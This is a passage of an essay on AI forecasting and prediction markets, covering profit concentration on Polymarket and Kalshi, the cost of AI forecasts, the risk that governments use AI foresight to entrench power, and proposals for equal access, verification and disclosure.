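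Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders who did well one month tended to do somewhat better the next, but the researchers caution that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. Profits were even more concentrated in betting on the November 2026 US midterms. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million, and more than half of accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

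Automated trading accounts for much of this, but it isn't the same as AI forecasting. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* describes an analysis where about 5% of accounts, which behaved like bots, made 75% of the trades by value and a profit of $131 million. Less active traders lost the same amount. A bot can earn such profits by reacting quickly, without forecasting better than people do. In Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, one professional says he changes his offers on Kalshi 30 times a second. None of these analyses shows how much of the losses went to AI forecasters. Kalshi replies that profits are similarly concentrated in many financial markets, and that its users are more likely to make money than day traders or customers of traditional bookmakers.

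Using AI hasn't always protected people from losing money. Mint reported that John Pederson, a former restaurant cook, borrowed money to bet on Kalshi while recovering from a car crash. A sports strategy he developed with AI helped him reach $41,000. He then bet all of it that a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost.

The losing bettors pay for forecasts that everyone can use, because market prices are public. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, by a co-author of the research, reports that one day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of the outcomes, against 62% for Wall Street analysts. His separate study of 1.7 million accounts attributes the markets' accuracy to an informed minority. Klement on Investing's *Can prediction markets predict?* summarises a study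 in which Kalshi predicted American interest rates about as well as a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, and updated its forecasts continuously. Kalshi did better than economists' consensus on headline inflation but worse on unemployment.

So trading can produce a shared benefit, but mostly on topics people like to bet on. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

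### The case for wide benefit

A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Scott Alexander's cold forecast cost $8. A charity deciding on a $5,000 grant could easily pay that, but it couldn't justify hiring a human team. The human team also helps the client work out what to ask, so the two products aren't quite the same.

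The technology isn't hard to copy either. Small open models can forecast reasonably well after training, and Jeffrey Liang's cheap bot won the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the large AI companies' chatbots are about 9 to 12 months behind specialised systems at forecasting, and expects the companies to add similar features. A year's delay matters much less to a health agency than to a trader. The agency loses a little accuracy, but the trader competes with people who have newer systems and may lose the whole advantage.

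Cheap forecasts therefore don't give ordinary people a good chance in the markets. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets, and Alexander advises his readers to stay out of them. Free forecasts from well-known experts already had a mixed record. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that anyone who followed any of three public election models in the national presidential race lost at least 92 cents per dollar, though one race can't show that the models were bad. Following one of the models in House districts earned 58 cents per dollar, but those contracts made up less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election markets, so few people could have profited this way.

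It is easiest to spread the benefits widely when people use forecasts to choose a grant, prepare for a flood or decide whether to move house. These people only need a forecast that is better than their own guess, even if a hedge fund has a slightly better one.

### The case for concentration

Forecasters with more money can still buy better information. The Roosevelt Institute cites one trading firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, AI coding agents and servers. La Gazette France expects the most advanced products to stay with professional clients for now because individuals can't afford them. A single forecast is cheap, but updating 1,000 questions every day at $8 each would cost about $2.9 million a year, which a large fund could afford and a local newspaper could not.

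AI companies can also use their best models before anyone else. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden expects this to give them a big advantage when the most powerful systems arrive. The advantage in short-range forecasting is probably modest now. Plain models improve by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, so six months of exclusive use would give a lead of about 5 points. That is like giving 60% to an outcome that everyone else gives 57%. A trader could profit from such a difference, but it would change few government decisions. Faster progress in AI would increase the advantage from each month of exclusive use. The advantage might also be larger in strategy, where nobody has a good way to measure it.

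People with power also know things that outside forecasters can't find out, because they make the decisions. American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using secret information to make over $400,000 from Polymarket bets related to the capture of Venezuela's president. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets on military events won 52% of the time. If prices were accurate, long shots would win much less than half the time, so inside knowledge is a plausible explanation, though not the only one. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of Polymarket's largest winners.

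A forecast is more useful to someone who can act on it. If a forecast shows that a drought is likely, a grain company with warehouses can buy early and sell when prices rise, while a small farmer with no savings may read the same forecast and be unable to act on it.

### Could a government use foresight to stay in power?

A commenter on an essay by Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a government with authoritarian tendencies might be the first to get better strategic advice from AI and use it to make its power permanent. It wouldn't need to deceive the public, and outsiders might never learn that the system existed. For example, a ruling party could forecast which court case would set off mass protests and have the judge replaced a year earlier, when few people were paying attention.

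Nobody in the discussion offers a real case of this, and the evidence that AI can give good strategic advice is still thin, so the worry is about future systems. Even then, forecasting would add most to powers the government already has. An opposition party with the same forecast could warn people about the judge but couldn't stop the replacement by itself.

An opposition with a less capable tool than the government's might still detect a plan to concentrate power, because checking whether a proposal does this is often easier than designing one that does. But the opposition must be able to see the proposal and know what to look for, and a clever government could divide the plan into ten harmless-looking reforms.

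Secrecy makes it hard to know which state is ahead in AI forecasting. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared because "maybe Russia or China has better systems". He gave no evidence, and fear of foreign rivals helps a company that sells forecasts to Western customers. But public leaderboards can't rule this out, because a government with a better system would have no reason to enter it. Chinese developers do have capable underlying models. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lost the least of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Kalshi, but that is little evidence of what the Russian or Chinese government has built.

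### Equal access and public forecasts

Finnveden suggests that if these systems become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need to get them at about the same time so that they can check one another. This would mainly restrain a ruling party or a leading AI company. In the election example, giving both parties the forecast removes the advantage. The idea is supported by reasoning like this rather than by experience, since nobody appears to have tried it.

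Equal access to forecasting software wouldn't give everyone equal access to intelligence reports or equal power to act. Someone would also have to enforce an equal-access rule, and the government that benefits from being first would have little reason to do so. The market already partly equalizes access to short-range forecasts, because an opposition party can buy them for a few dollars.

Public forecasting services would help most with shared problems. They would also restrain traders, since publishing an accurate forecast removes the profit from knowing it privately. Finnveden proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions, or review how other parts of government use it. Such an agency would make it harder for ministers to claim that nobody had warned them. Kalshi's record of pricing interest rates shows that free public forecasts can be good.

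The evidence that people use forecasts is much less encouraging. In January 2026, traders had bet $6 million on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and the price implied a 20% chance. Alexander noted that articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention the figure, although it addressed the first question most readers would ask. He offers several possible explanations, including that journalists haven't yet caught on to prediction markets and that few people would act differently at 20% than at 40%. A public forecasting service would fix journalists' lack of awareness but not the other problems.

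### Verification and disclosure

Independent verification would restrain developers who exaggerate their systems' accuracy or bias their advice. Finnveden wants as many groups as possible to have a technically competent body they trust, so organisations with different political loyalties could all examine the same system. They could also train their own systems and compare the answers, though similar models can make the same mistake. Independent verification is the proposal with the best evidence. Metaculus and ForecastBench already score companies' systems independently, and Zhang and colleagues' trading test shows that outsiders can check claims about profits too. But these tests all cover questions that resolve soon, and inspectors can't examine a system if a government keeps its existence secret.

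Alexander proposes prediction markets as another check. If a Chinese and an American system disagree, he would trust the one that wins money from the other. A biased forecaster would lose money in such a market, but one with inside information would make money. The market also can't settle a disagreement about the next twenty years in time to help.

Disclosure rules could restrain several groups. Finnveden favours requiring developers to explain how their systems decide what to tell people, and banning anyone from paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer. Disclosure rules for trading platforms would require them to publish records of trades. The Roosevelt Institute could estimate losses on Kalshi only because a partner company, Dune, had made such records public. On 13 May 2026, the website Sportico used them to report that ordinary bettors had lost $117 million on combined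 bets since January. Dune closed public access two days later and afterwards offered the data for $40,000, but it denies any connection to the report.

The episode shows that disclosure can reveal who loses, and that a company can stop disclosing when the law doesn't require it. It doesn't show that bettors lose less once they know the figures. A comparable rule for governments would require officials to record when they used an AI forecast and what it predicted, so that auditors or a later parliament could check, though a government that controls its auditors could ignore the rule.
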